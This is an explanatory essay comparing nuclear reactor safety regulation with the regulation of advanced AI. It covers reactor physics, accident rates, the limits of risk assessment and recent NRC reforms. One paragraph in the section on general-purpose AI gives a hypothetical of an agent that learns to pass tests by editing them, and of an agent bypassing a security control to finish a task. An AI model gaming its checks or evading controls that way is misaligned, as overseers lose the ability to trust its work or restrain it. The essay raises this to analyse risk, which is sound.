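# What nuclear reactor safety regulation depends on, and whether advanced AI has it

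## Reactors, their regulator and the AI systems compared with them

Nuclear reactor safety regulation is the set of laws, technical rules and inspections through which governments try to stop nuclear power plants from releasing radioactive material. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates reactors using three instruments, which are licensing, defense in depth and probabilistic risk assessment. People who want governments to regulate advanced artificial intelligence often point to these instruments as a model, because the nuclear industry has long had to manage rare and potentially disastrous accidents. Each instrument gives the assurance its users claim for it only if certain preconditions hold for the machine, the ways it can fail and the people who run it. Whether the nuclear model suits AI depends largely on whether AI systems meet the preconditions that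 reactors met, or at least came close to meeting.

### Why a reactor that has shut down can still melt

A nuclear plant boils water to turn a turbine, as a coal plant does, but its heat comes from splitting atoms. In a staff training course, the NRC (2017) explains this process using uranium-235, a form of uranium that makes up about 0.7 percent of the uranium in natural ore and 3.5 to 5 percent of that in reactor fuel. When a uranium-235 atom absorbs a slow-moving neutron, it usually splits, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these split more atoms, creating a chain reaction. Most of the new neutrons leak out of the core, the part of the reactor that holds the fuel, or end up in material that does not split. When each split leads on average to exactly one more, the reaction continues at constant power. Engineers call this state criticality, and it is normal for a running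 reactor.

Operators control the power by sliding control rods, which absorb neutrons, into or out of the core. The cooling water carries off heat and also slows the neutrons. As the water heats up, it becomes less dense and slows fewer of them, so in American designs a rise in power tends to correct itself. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 behaved differently. In an emergency, the protection system inserts all the rods within two to four seconds, and the chain reaction dies away.

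A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because split atoms leave radioactive fragments that go on decaying, and control rods have no effect on that decay. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a handbook chapter, puts this heat at roughly 7 percent of the earlier power at the moment of shutdown, about 2 percent within an hour and 1 percent within a day. After that it falls much more slowly, because the fragments include hundreds of radioactive species, some of them long-lived. For a reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat, 1 percent is 10 megawatts, enough to boil away about four liters of water every second. The plant therefore needs working pumps, power and water for weeks or months after shutdown.

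If cooling fails, the fuel heats up. According to the NRC, a fuel pellet averages about 1,400°F (760°C) in normal operation. The metal around it can suffer damage above 1,800°F (980°C), and at sustained temperatures above 2,200°F (1,200°C) the metal reacts with water to produce flammable hydrogen. The fuel itself melts at about 5,200°F (2,870°C). Core damage means overheating that melts or breaks up the fuel, and preventing it is the main aim of reactor safety engineering.

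Three physical barriers stand between the radioactive fragments and the public:

- the fuel cladding, which consists of sealed metal tubes around the fuel pellets;
- the cooling-system boundary, meaning the steel vessel that holds the core and the pipes attached to it;
- the containment building, a large and often dome-shaped structure around the reactor and its safety equipment.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 tested all three. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the NRC's own history, traces it to a relief valve that stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control-room readings were confusing, and the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water to a trickle. Decay heat then melted about half of the core. The cladding had failed and the cooling system was open at the valve, but the containment held. The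 reactor contained 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131, and fewer than 20 curies escaped.

Containment was a less certain backstop than that result suggests. In October 1967, a task force of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, reported that a loss of cooling water could lead to a breach of containment if the emergency cooling also failed. Reactors had grown and produced more decay heat, but manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Walker and Wellock call this finding a milestone because regulators could no longer assume the building would hold and had to put far more weight on preventing meltdowns.

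### The regulator and its three instruments

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the government's monopoly on nuclear technology. A second law, in 1954, opened the field to private companies and left the AEC to continue the weapons program, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. The NRC's historians judge that these tasks proved incompatible within one agency, and an early case supports their view. In August 1956 the commissioners voted three to one to let a group of utilities start building an unusually complex type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's own panel of outside experts had found too little information to assure that it could run there without endangering the public. The permit required the company to settle the open questions before operating the plant. Even so, one commissioner in the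 majority conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily issue such a permit, and argued that waiting "might delay a very important program."

The AEC's regulatory staff also fell behind its workload, growing by about half between 1965 and 1970 while its licensing and inspection caseload rose by about 600 percent. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, giving the development work to another body and only regulation to the new NRC, which opened in January 1975. The Office for Nuclear Regulation does the equivalent job in the United Kingdom. The International Atomic Energy Agency, an intergovernmental organization in Vienna, publishes safety standards and reviews national practice but does not license reactors.

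Under licensing, nobody may build or run a reactor until a regulator has accepted the evidence that it is safe. After approval, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees each plant throughout its lifetime and can enforce the terms of the license.

Defense in depth means using several successive layers of protection so that no single failure causes a release. In the NRC's glossary entry, *Defense in depth*, these layers include access controls, physical barriers, backup safety functions and emergency response. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) note in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people have not always defined the term consistently.

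Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often accidents will happen by listing accident sequences and combining the probabilities of their steps. According to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, analysts start with initiating events, the disturbances that begin a sequence, such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power. They work out how the plant and its operators might respond, then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a damaged core. The total is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year.

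Regulators use the three together and rely more heavily on the others when one is weak. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, updated in 2024, describes two ways to stay confident when a risk estimate is uncertain. The agency can require margins and layers generous enough to cover the uncertainty, or it can improve the estimate until a smaller margin gives the same confidence. The document describes the uncertainty in core damage estimates as relatively small because engineers understand a reactor's protective systems so well. Estimates of how much radioactive material would then escape are less precise, and estimates of the harm to people and property are the least precise. The arithmetic would be much the same for any technology, but the estimates also depend on knowledge of pumps, valves and metals that is particular to reactors. Without comparable knowledge of another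 technology, an agency would learn very little from the same calculations.

### General-purpose AI systems

A general-purpose AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. The output for a given input depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them. Developers set these weights through training instead of choosing each one by hand. The model predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and a program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After an immense number of repetitions, the model can do things like translate, program or answer chemistry questions, though nobody wrote down how to do them. The system is called "general-purpose" because it can do many tasks its developers never specified, and they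 learn much of what it can do by testing it after training.

Right after this stage, a model mostly just continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further, on a smaller set of examples or on tasks where people or programs score the answers, until it follows instructions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning alters the same weights as the original training, so a later round can add an ability or remove a refusal, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the current limit of capability, also surround the model with standing instructions, filters that screen inputs and outputs, and connections to other software. The same weights can behave quite differently when these parts change.

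Developers release models in two main ways. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests through an interface, such as a chat window or a connection for other programs. It can then record what people ask, block certain uses, change the model or withdraw it. A developer can instead publish the weights. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it, fine-tune it and remove its filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Theft of private weights would have much the same effect. Weights are a computer file that can easily be copied, unlike a reactor's fuel, which weighs many tonnes and stays in one building at a known location.

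Many current AI systems are agents, meaning models that act through tools. A surrounding program passes the model's output to a web browser, command line or other software, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the task is done or someone stops it. A person has to act on a chat model's bad advice for it to do damage, but an agent with access to a company's servers can delete files, send messages or install software itself, often faster than anyone reads the log.

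The harms at issue come either from misuse or from a system acting outside its instructions. In misuse, a person sets out to do damage and the system helps, for instance by finding weaknesses in a hospital's network, supplying missing steps for a biological weapon or running a fraud on thousands of people at once. A system can learn to act outside its instructions during training. For example, a developer might train an agent to write programs that pass a set of tests. The agent can also pass by editing the tests, and if the scoring does not catch this, training will strengthen the habit. An agent with that habit and wide access could bypass a security control because the control kept it from finishing a task. This can happen without anyone intending harm and without any part of the model that an engineer would recognize as broken.

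Reactor regulators also deal with people who mean harm. As terrorist attacks increased in the 1970s, the AEC and then the NRC tightened their rules on plant security and the transport of nuclear material. But regulators handled theft and sabotage separately, and the core damage frequency mainly covers accidents. AI risks can't be divided as neatly, because a request to find flaws in a piece of software may come from its owner or from a thief, and the model does the same work for both.

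### Five conditions

Licensing, defense in depth and PRA presuppose five conditions in particular:

- Known and unchanging behavior. A regulator approves a plant on the strength of an analysis, and the approval is worth something only as long as the running machine behaves as the analysis predicted.
- Failure modes that can be listed in advance. A risk estimate covers the accident sequences that analysts thought to include, and it is silent about the rest.
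- Safety layers that fail independently. The NRC (2016) treats redundancy, such as several pumps in place of one, as a separate principle from independence, since spare pumps add little if a single flood can stop them all.
- Equipment that can be inspected. An inspector has to be able to examine a pipe or test a valve and learn from it whether the part will work when the plant needs it.
- A small number of identifiable operators. A license binds only those whom the regulator can find, and whom it can order to stop.

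## The argument in four premises, and whether reactor regulation worked

The case against using nuclear regulation as a model for AI comes down to four premises:

1. Licensing, defense in depth and probabilistic risk assessment kept reactor accidents rare.
2. They did so because the five conditions held for reactors.
3. General-purpose AI does not meet those conditions.
4. Nothing else can stand in for them.

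If all four premises are true, the nuclear model cannot provide the same assurance about AI safety that it provided about reactor safety. Its instruments might still do some good, and governments might regulate AI in other ways.

Premise 1 sets the standard, because "the same assurance" can only mean as much assurance as reactor regulators really had. Premise 2 is a causal claim, and it could be wrong in two ways. Accidents may have stayed rare for an unrelated reason, such as utilities building few plants, in which case the safety record isn't evidence that the instruments worked. Or the conditions may have failed fairly often while accidents stayed rare. In that case regulators can evidently manage without those conditions, and it matters less that AI lacks them.

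### What "precondition" can mean

In the strictest sense, a precondition is something a method needs in order to be valid. PRA, for example, counts only the accident sequences that analysts list. If the list omits a sequence that happens once in 1,000 reactor-years, a total of one in 100,000 is too low by a factor of about 100, even if the arithmetic is correct. On this reading, the argument depends almost entirely on premise 3. A regulator could run the same calculation on an AI system, but the result would be at most a lower bound on the true risk, and nobody would know how far below the true risk it was. More money would help only if it produced the missing knowledge.

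The strict reading is awkward for premise 2, though, because reactors did not fully meet the conditions either. If the conditions are all-or-nothing, the calculations were never valid for reactors and there is no assurance to transfer. Anyone who uses the word this way has to explain how closely a condition must be met.

A condition can also be merely helpful, meaning that a regulatory instrument can work without it but needs more resources or is less precise. Having few operators looks like such a condition. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, and the NRC stations inspectors at each plant, but governments also license hundreds of thousands of pilots and many millions of drivers. If the conditions are only helpful, premise 3 means that regulating AI would require more staff or wider safety margins, or rely on rougher estimates. Premise 4 then looks doubtful, because extra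 staff and wider margins are substitutes for the missing conditions, and the NRC already uses wider margins to compensate for uncertain estimates.

Other conditions exist because a regulator insisted on them. Reactor operators are easy to identify largely because the 1954 law made them get licenses. The behavior of early reactors was not well understood, and the AEC let construction of the plant near Detroit begin with safety questions still open. Where regulation produced a condition, it matters little that AI lacks it today, since reactors lacked it too at the same stage. The argument then depends on premise 4, which has to mean that no law could create the condition for AI. A law could probably make a developer leave a model's weights unchanged after approval, or keep them on its own computers, but it could not make the developer know every way the model might fail if no method exists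 for finding out.

The same condition can be a precondition in more than one of these senses. For example, multiplying the failure probabilities of two safety layers gives a valid risk estimate only if the layers fail independently, or if analysts know how dependent they are. But regulators also created much of that independence by requiring plants to separate their equipment. Premises 2 to 4 therefore need to be tested one condition at a time, while premise 1 can be tested as a whole against several decades of accidents.

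### Counting melted cores

The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first systematic PRA of nuclear power plants. It estimated the chance of a core melt at "about one in 20,000 per reactor per year" (quoted in Rose and Sweeting, 2016, *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*). At that rate, 100 reactors would have about a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. Dividing the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years gives an observed rate to compare with this estimate. A reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year.

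In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) counted core damage at eight reactors over the 15,247 reactor-years that commercial plants had accumulated by the end of 2012: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima (2011). Rose and Sweeting counted four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years to the end of 2011. They treated Fukushima as one accident and left out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald, but included a 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland that Raju did not count.

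Nobody seems to have published a current total. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2026) listed 417 reactors in operation in July 2026. As a rough estimate, adding 417 reactor-years for each of the nearly 14 years since the end of 2012 brings the total to about 21,000. There has been no further core damage at a commercial plant in that time.

| What is counted | Accidents | To the end of 2011 or 2012 | To late 2026 (estimate) |
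|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list, each Fukushima reactor separately | 8 | 1 in 1,900 reactor-years | 1 in 2,600 |
| Raju's list, Fukushima once | 6 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Rose and Sweeting's list, Fukushima once | 4 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 5,300 |
| American plants only | 1 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 5,200 |

Some of the disagreement is about how much damage counts. About 50 kilograms of fuel melted at Saint-Laurent in 1969, compared with half the core at Three Mile Island. Saint-Laurent belongs on the list under the usual definition of core damage, but the accident is weak evidence about the danger to the public.

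Raju argues that Fukushima should count as three accidents because all three damaged reactors contributed years of operation to the denominator. He is right about the rate, since core damage frequency is measured per reactor. But one tsunami struck all three, and the standard formula for the uncertainty around such a rate assumes that accidents happen independently. Rose and Sweeting are therefore right to count Fukushima as one event when they calculate that uncertainty. Their 95 percent range runs from one accident in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548.

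The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one in 20,000 lies outside that range. At that rate worldwide, 21,000 reactor-years would have produced about one accident on average. By the same formula, the chance of four or more is about 2 percent, and of six or more, below one in 1,000. So the world's reactors have almost certainly melted more often than the study estimated, perhaps four to eight times as often.

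That comparison is a little unfair to the study, which examined American reactors. American plants have run for roughly 5,200 reactor-years and had one core-damage accident. At a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, there would be about a 23 percent chance of at least one accident by now, so the record is consistent with the estimate. But a single accident in that many years is also consistent with any true rate between about one in 900 and one in 200,000. Both lists also exclude experimental plants, such as the reactor near Detroit where part of the fuel melted in 1966. Including it would double the American count.

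Later estimates varied more. According to Rose and Sweeting, studies of particular American and German reactors gave averages from one in 250,000 to one in 2,900 a year, and the highest is close to the rate in the worldwide record. Manufacturers' figures for new designs are far lower. Raju cites about one in 1.4 million for the French EPR and one in 2 million for the Westinghouse AP1000. He calculates that the record almost certainly rules out a rate as low as one in 10 million, even if safety improved exponentially over time. This is strong evidence that the existing fleet has not been that safe, but weaker evidence about the AP1000, which had not yet entered service when he wrote.

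Raju adds that the industry's efforts to limit its legal liability show that it does not trust its own risk estimates. This doesn't follow, because a company might sensibly want protection from a ruinous loss even if it believed the chance was one in a million.

Counting releases of radioactive material instead of damaged cores changes the rate again. Raju lists five reactors with large releases, including Three Mile Island, although its containment held. Excluding it leaves four reactors at two sites, or about one reactor per 5,000 reactor-years. None of the four was in the United States.

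We can't tell from these counts what kept accidents rare. PRA did not exist when fuel melted at Dumfries and at Saint-Laurent in 1969, and the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had no Western-style containment building. American plants only began producing their own risk assessments in the late 1980s. They have since run for nearly 4,000 reactor-years without core damage, but a fleet with a true rate of one core-damage accident per 4,000 reactor-years would have more than a one in three chance of the same record. Luck could also explain the lack of accidents worldwide since Fukushima. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, there was about a one in five chance of having none since 2012.

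Smaller incidents are more common and might show a trend sooner. Rose and Sweeting used a list of 99 incidents and accidents and found that the yearly chance of one at a given reactor fell from 1 in 100 in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010. A shorter list of 16 more serious events showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. The data are poor because the IAEA keeps countries' reports public for only 12 months, so researchers rely on newspapers and scattered records. American plants had 54 events on the longer list, but would have had about 15 at the rate seen in other countries. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants had more accidents or the United States reported them more fully.

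Premise 1 therefore holds in a modest form. Core damage has been rare, but more frequent worldwide than the best-known early estimate, and the record is too limited to show how much regulation contributed to that rarity.

### Whether anyone can calculate that a reactor is safe

A regulator judging a new design has no accident record and must rely on calculation. John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, argues that calculation is inadequate for this. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) makes the case using the AP1000, which the NRC first certified in 2005. Westinghouse estimated the AP1000's core-melt frequency at about one in 2.4 million years, slightly lower than the frequency Raju cites.

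Engineers can't measure a reactor's reliability the usual way, by running many copies and counting the failures, because reactors are too few and too varied and the regulator needs an answer before the first one runs. Instead, they test the components, model how the components interact, and infer how often the whole plant will fail. Every test and model differs a little from the real plant. Such errors hardly matter in most engineering, because a bridge can stand even if the theory behind it is slightly off, but a claim of one failure in 2.4 million years leaves almost no room for them.

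Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the AP1000 analysis missed something important, and that in that case the true rate is one in 3,000, roughly the historical rate for the world's reactors. The expected rate is then about one in 30,000, some 80 times worse than the official figure, even though the analysts are probably right. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that they are wrong. The official figure would be credible only if they were more than 99.9 percent sure that they had missed nothing of that size.

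Downer and Ramana add that engineers need much the same knowledge to predict a reactor's failures as to prevent them, so a gap in a designer's understanding can also cause a flaw in the reactor. Uncertainty about the estimate is therefore a reason to expect the reactor to be less reliable than claimed. The problem is worse for the AP1000 because its emergency cooling relies on gravity and natural air flow instead of the powered pumps the industry has used for decades. This may well make the reactor safer, but analysts have less experience with it.

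Regulators use these numbers for more than comparing designs. According to Downer and Ramana, they treat accidents on the scale of Fukushima as too improbable to plan for, which affects where companies may build reactors and how far evacuation plans extend. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) examines how the credibility of such calculations held up after the disaster. The AEC was more candid when it discussed its 1957 study of a worst-case accident. It put the probability at around one in a million a year but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

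One objection is that regulators also approve new airliners on the basis of extremely low calculated failure rates, and the airliners turn out to be about as reliable as predicted. Downer accepts this but argues that the methods behind it are peculiar to aviation. Airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft for millions of hours a year, so manufacturers can find errors in service and correct them before the next model. Reactors provide some of this feedback, but much less. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, grant that PRA has defects when used to state a plant's total risk, and recommend supplementing it with statistics on precursors, meaning events that went part of the way toward core damage. Precursors happen often enough that counting them could help check a claimed rate of one in several thousand, though it would not establish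 a rate of one in a million.

Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, offers a more practical defense of PRA in *Safe Enough?*. He covers the regulators' mistakes and does not set out to rebut Downer, but he presents risk assessment as a tool that changed what engineers paid attention to. The 1975 study ranked small leaks and operator errors as more dangerous than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had focused on, and Three Mile Island supported this ranking four years later. A risk assessment can be badly wrong about the total risk and still help engineers decide which valve to fix first. As plants used PRA to direct their maintenance, emergency shutdowns fell by about three-quarters, and the average plant's output rose from 55 percent of its potential in the early 1980s to nearly 90 percent. Shutdowns are frequent enough for anyone to check the improvement.

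Better everyday reliability is only indirect evidence about rare disasters, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* quotes an episode from Wellock's book in which two operators had to restart a plant's backup cooling pumps by hand. They ran down several floors to locked basement rooms, ignoring a rule against running, and the slower man threw his keys to the faster one. An analyst can estimate the probability that operators will recover the pumps, but would struggle to justify a precise figure.

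Wellock and Downer can both be right. Risk assessment may well have made reactors safer, as premise 1 requires, without letting anyone know in advance how safe a particular reactor is. The argument about AI should therefore not rely on the nuclear industry's published figures as a measure of the assurance that reactors achieved.

### Whether safety came from building so little

Critics who think regulation was too strict accept that accidents have been rare but object that it kept reactors from being built. Between 1978 and 2013, American utilities started no reactors that they later finished. They canceled more than 100 orders in the 1970s and early 1980s, about 40 percent of them before the Three Mile Island accident. Regulation was part of the reason. In a Department of Energy survey, utility executives named it as a factor in 38 of 100 cancellations. Electricity demand was also growing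 more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Utilities burned more coal and gas in place of the canceled plants, which caused deaths from air pollution. Whether strict regulation caused more deaths than it prevented depends on how many reactors utilities would have built under looser rules, which nobody knows.

Building fewer reactors reduces the number of accidents, but it does not directly lower the rate per reactor-year, which is what the table measures. It may lower the rate indirectly, by avoiding the risky period just after startup. Three Mile Island's second reactor melted about three months after it entered commercial service, and Raju notes that Greifswald's accident also came soon after that reactor started up. A country that stops opening reactors also spends decades learning how its existing ones behave. Some of the good American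 record since 1979 is probably due to an aging, familiar fleet. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a regulator would rarely have a mature system to oversee.

### The rules now changing

The cost objection has become American policy. In July 2024 the ADVANCE Act added efficiency to the NRC's legal mission, which had covered only public health and safety. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and reach licensing decisions by fixed deadlines. In March 2026 the agency finalized Part 53, a licensing framework that relies heavily on risk estimates and applies to any type of reactor, whereas the older rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water.

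The largest change is still a proposal. On July 1, 2026, the NRC published a 553-page draft containing 17 measures, on subjects ranging from reactor siting to emergency planning. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to send the commissioners a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. No final version had appeared by late November. Nieh described the changes as optional routes for applicants that would remove "unnecessary conservatism" without lowering safety.

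One measure in the draft would define which accidents the rules require a plant to be built to withstand, and would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks." Deciding that an accident is not credible requires estimating its probability, so regulation would rely more on such estimates where Downer thinks they are weakest.

The NRC has finished several smaller changes, though not all are in force:

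- On October 22 it finalized a rule that lets companies reuse safety evidence from reactors the Energy Department or the military has already authorized. The NRC set it to take effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. As late as November 23, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), the agency's guidance on the rule still described it as "being published separately."
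- On November 3 it published new procedures for hearings in which outside parties challenge a license. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that these set strict completion dates and apply to cases announced from December 3. The NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who are not lawyers.
- On November 17 it narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts whose predecessors warned about the Detroit reactor in 1956. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would no longer routinely review license renewals or the NRC's safety research. The change takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant objections by December 17.

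The October rule drew the clearest opposition. Skeptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized the NRC, and state energy bodies in Oregon and New York. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents feared the rule would bypass independent civilian review, partly because some of the evidence might be classified. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and two reactor companies, called the traditional process slow and expensive. The NRC replied that applicants must still meet every existing requirement and added wording to the rule to make this explicit.

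How well a requirement works depends on the staff who check it, though. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced people and replacing them with "interns and fellows." The White House budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more jobs.

A separate proposal from July would end the rule that plants keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limits. It was still pending in late August, according to Brumfiel (2026), *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warned that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. The physicist von Hippel (2026), in *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences*, objected that the administration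 was giving visibility to a fringe theory that low doses of radiation are good for people. This dispute is mostly about routine exposure and has little bearing on how often reactor cores melt.

Researchers who want the reforms to succeed make a more fundamental criticism. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, expect courts to read "efficient" as requiring that a rule's benefits exceed its costs. Defense in depth and wide safety margins often fail that test, because they add protection beyond what the estimates show to be worthwhile, and the researchers urge the NRC to resolve the conflict in favor of efficiency. They also warn that existing PRA methods are inadequate for advanced reactors because they rely on operating data from water-cooled plants. This combination is troubling because margins exist to cover errors in the estimates, and the NRC would have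 less reason to demand them just as it began licensing the designs for which the estimates are least reliable.

Joslin and colleagues reject the view that a less independent NRC must lead to accidents, and point out that the Environmental Protection Agency has saved many lives under direct presidential control. But accidents are too rare to show soon whether they are right. At a rate of one core melt per 5,200 reactor-years, the 94 American reactors would average one about every 55 years. If the reforms doubled the risk, the average interval would still be nearly 28 years.

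## Known and unchanging behavior

When people describe reactors as running on stable physics, they may mean any of four things:

- The laws that govern the machine do not change.
- The process inside the machine limits itself when something disturbs it.
- Engineers know the machine well enough to predict what it will do.
- The machine stays the one that the regulator approved.

Of the things that make reactors predictable, only the unchanging laws of physics required no work. Designers had to build in the self-limiting behavior, researchers needed decades to fill gaps in the knowledge, and plants would drift away from their approved designs without a rule to prevent it.

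### Laws that do not change

Uranium splits the same way in every reactor, so a measurement from one laboratory holds for all of them. The arithmetic in a learned model is also fixed. The same weights, input and random choices give the same output if the computers multiply and add the numbers in the same order.

A language model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, but an operator can set it to always pick the most likely one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, 2025) reports that an open-weight model with this setting still gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times. The server handled requests in batches whose size depended on how busy it was, and the rounding errors varied with the batch size. After the researchers rewrote the software to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical.

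With enough effort, a developer can make a model as repeatable as any physical process. Its users are less predictable because, unlike neutrons, they adapt to safeguards. Someone who wants a blocked answer will keep rewording the request, and may publish whatever wording works. A model can therefore fail more often in its second month of use than in its first, even though the model hasn't changed.

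### A process that limits itself

Engineers measure how far a chain reaction is from steady power as reactivity, which is roughly the fraction by which each generation of neutrons outnumbers the one before. At a reactivity of 0.001, every 1,000 neutrons lead to about 1,001 in the next generation. In a water-cooled reactor, a generation lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second. If every neutron came straight from a splitting atom, power at that reactivity would multiply by *e* (about 2.72) every 0.1 seconds and be some 22,000 times higher after one second. Control rods, which take two to four seconds to go in, would be too slow to stop the rise.

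Engineers can control reactors because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons arrive late. Certain fragments of split uranium atoms release a neutron only when they decay, on average about 12 seconds later. As long as the reactivity is below 0.0065, the chain reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons. The time for power to multiply by *e* is then approximately

(0.0065 − 0.001) ÷ (0.08 × 0.001) ≈ 69 seconds,

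where 0.08 is the average fraction of the waiting fragments that decay each second. Power jumps by about 18 percent at the start and then climbs slowly enough for a person to respond. Above a reactivity of 0.0065, the reaction no longer depends on the late neutrons, and power can surge in a fraction of a second.

Delayed neutrons slow a rise in power, and temperature feedback ends it. Most reactor fuel is uranium-238, which absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, usually without splitting. Reactivity typically falls by 0.00002 for each degree Celsius the fuel warms, so a 50-degree rise cancels the 0.001 in the example. The cooling water also becomes less dense as it warms, which lowers reactivity more slowly. The AEC's 1971 general design criteria require the immediate feedback in a running power reactor to counteract a rapid increase in reactivity.

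The Soviet reactor design used at Chernobyl slowed neutrons with graphite blocks. Its cooling water mainly absorbed neutrons, so when the water boiled away, fewer were lost and the power rose. The fuel's own feedback usually outweighed this effect at normal power, but not at low power. On April 26, 1986, operators were running a test at about 200 megawatts of heat, far below the planned 700 and the reactor's full 3,200, and had withdrawn most of the control rods to keep the reactor running. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began moving into the core, which would take 18 seconds. Their graphite tips displaced water at the bottom of the core, which added reactivity there before the absorbing part of the rods arrived. Power surged within seconds and destroyed the reactor.

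The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the IAEA, at first mostly blamed the operators. Its report *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) shifted much of the blame to the design. Engineers had seen the effect of the rod tips during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody had changed the rods at Chernobyl or properly warned the operators. The physics had not changed, and some people in the Soviet nuclear industry knew about the danger. But the feedback reversed under conditions in which the plant rarely operated, and the operators didn't know where those conditions began.

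Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they draw comparisons with nuclear reactors, as well as with space probes and computer security. They use Chernobyl to illustrate how speed, narrow margins and a self-amplifying process can leave people no time to correct a mistake. Their point is about what makes an engineering problem hard, and they don't claim that AI fails the way a reactor does.

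A nuclear chain reaction is a weak comparison for a chat model answering a question, because the answer ends and nothing multiplies. The comparison fits better when developers use AI systems to build more capable ones. The counterpart to a reactor's multiplication factor would then be how much further progress each improvement makes possible. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) defines this as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles. If the number is above one, progress speeds up by itself until it nears some limit. Davidson and Houlden considered values from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. Skeptics reply that AI research also needs experiments, which need computing power that better software can't supply by itself.

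That range is the strongest part of the comparison, because a reactor operator knows the equivalent number to within a small fraction of the 0.0065 that separates a slow rise in power from a fast one. For AI, nobody knows which side of the line the process is on. AI may well have natural brakes, such as the cost of chips, but nobody has measured them. No regulator can make them a design requirement, as the AEC did with temperature feedback.

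### What engineers knew when reactors got their licenses

Engineers knew how neutrons behave, but they could not work out from that what would happen if a large cooling pipe broke. The water would flash into steam and rush out within seconds, and emergency pumps would have to refill the vessel against that flow while the fuel heated up. From 1966, containment could no longer be counted on to hold, so public safety depended on this emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at anything like full scale. The agency kept issuing construction permits anyway. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), some plants already in operation had "virtually no" emergency cooling.

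William Ergen, a reactor-safety expert, led the task force that warned about containment in 1967. Its other members were six people from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutes. The task force's report still expressed confidence in the existing cooling systems. Ergen and a minority of members thought many of its conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact" and considered publishing a dissent, but dropped the idea after the others agreed to revisions.

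Manufacturers thought their designs were already safe enough. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on safety research, objected that nobody could simulate an instantaneous break across a whole pipe "because things don't break that way." The AEC's outside advisers wanted evidence, and their executive secretary wrote in 1967 that it was difficult to say "just how much margin, if any," the safeguards had. The licensing staff agreed that the research was necessary but did not want to delay permits for it. Federal budget officials asked why safety research should cost more when the AEC was licensing reactors it had already judged safe.

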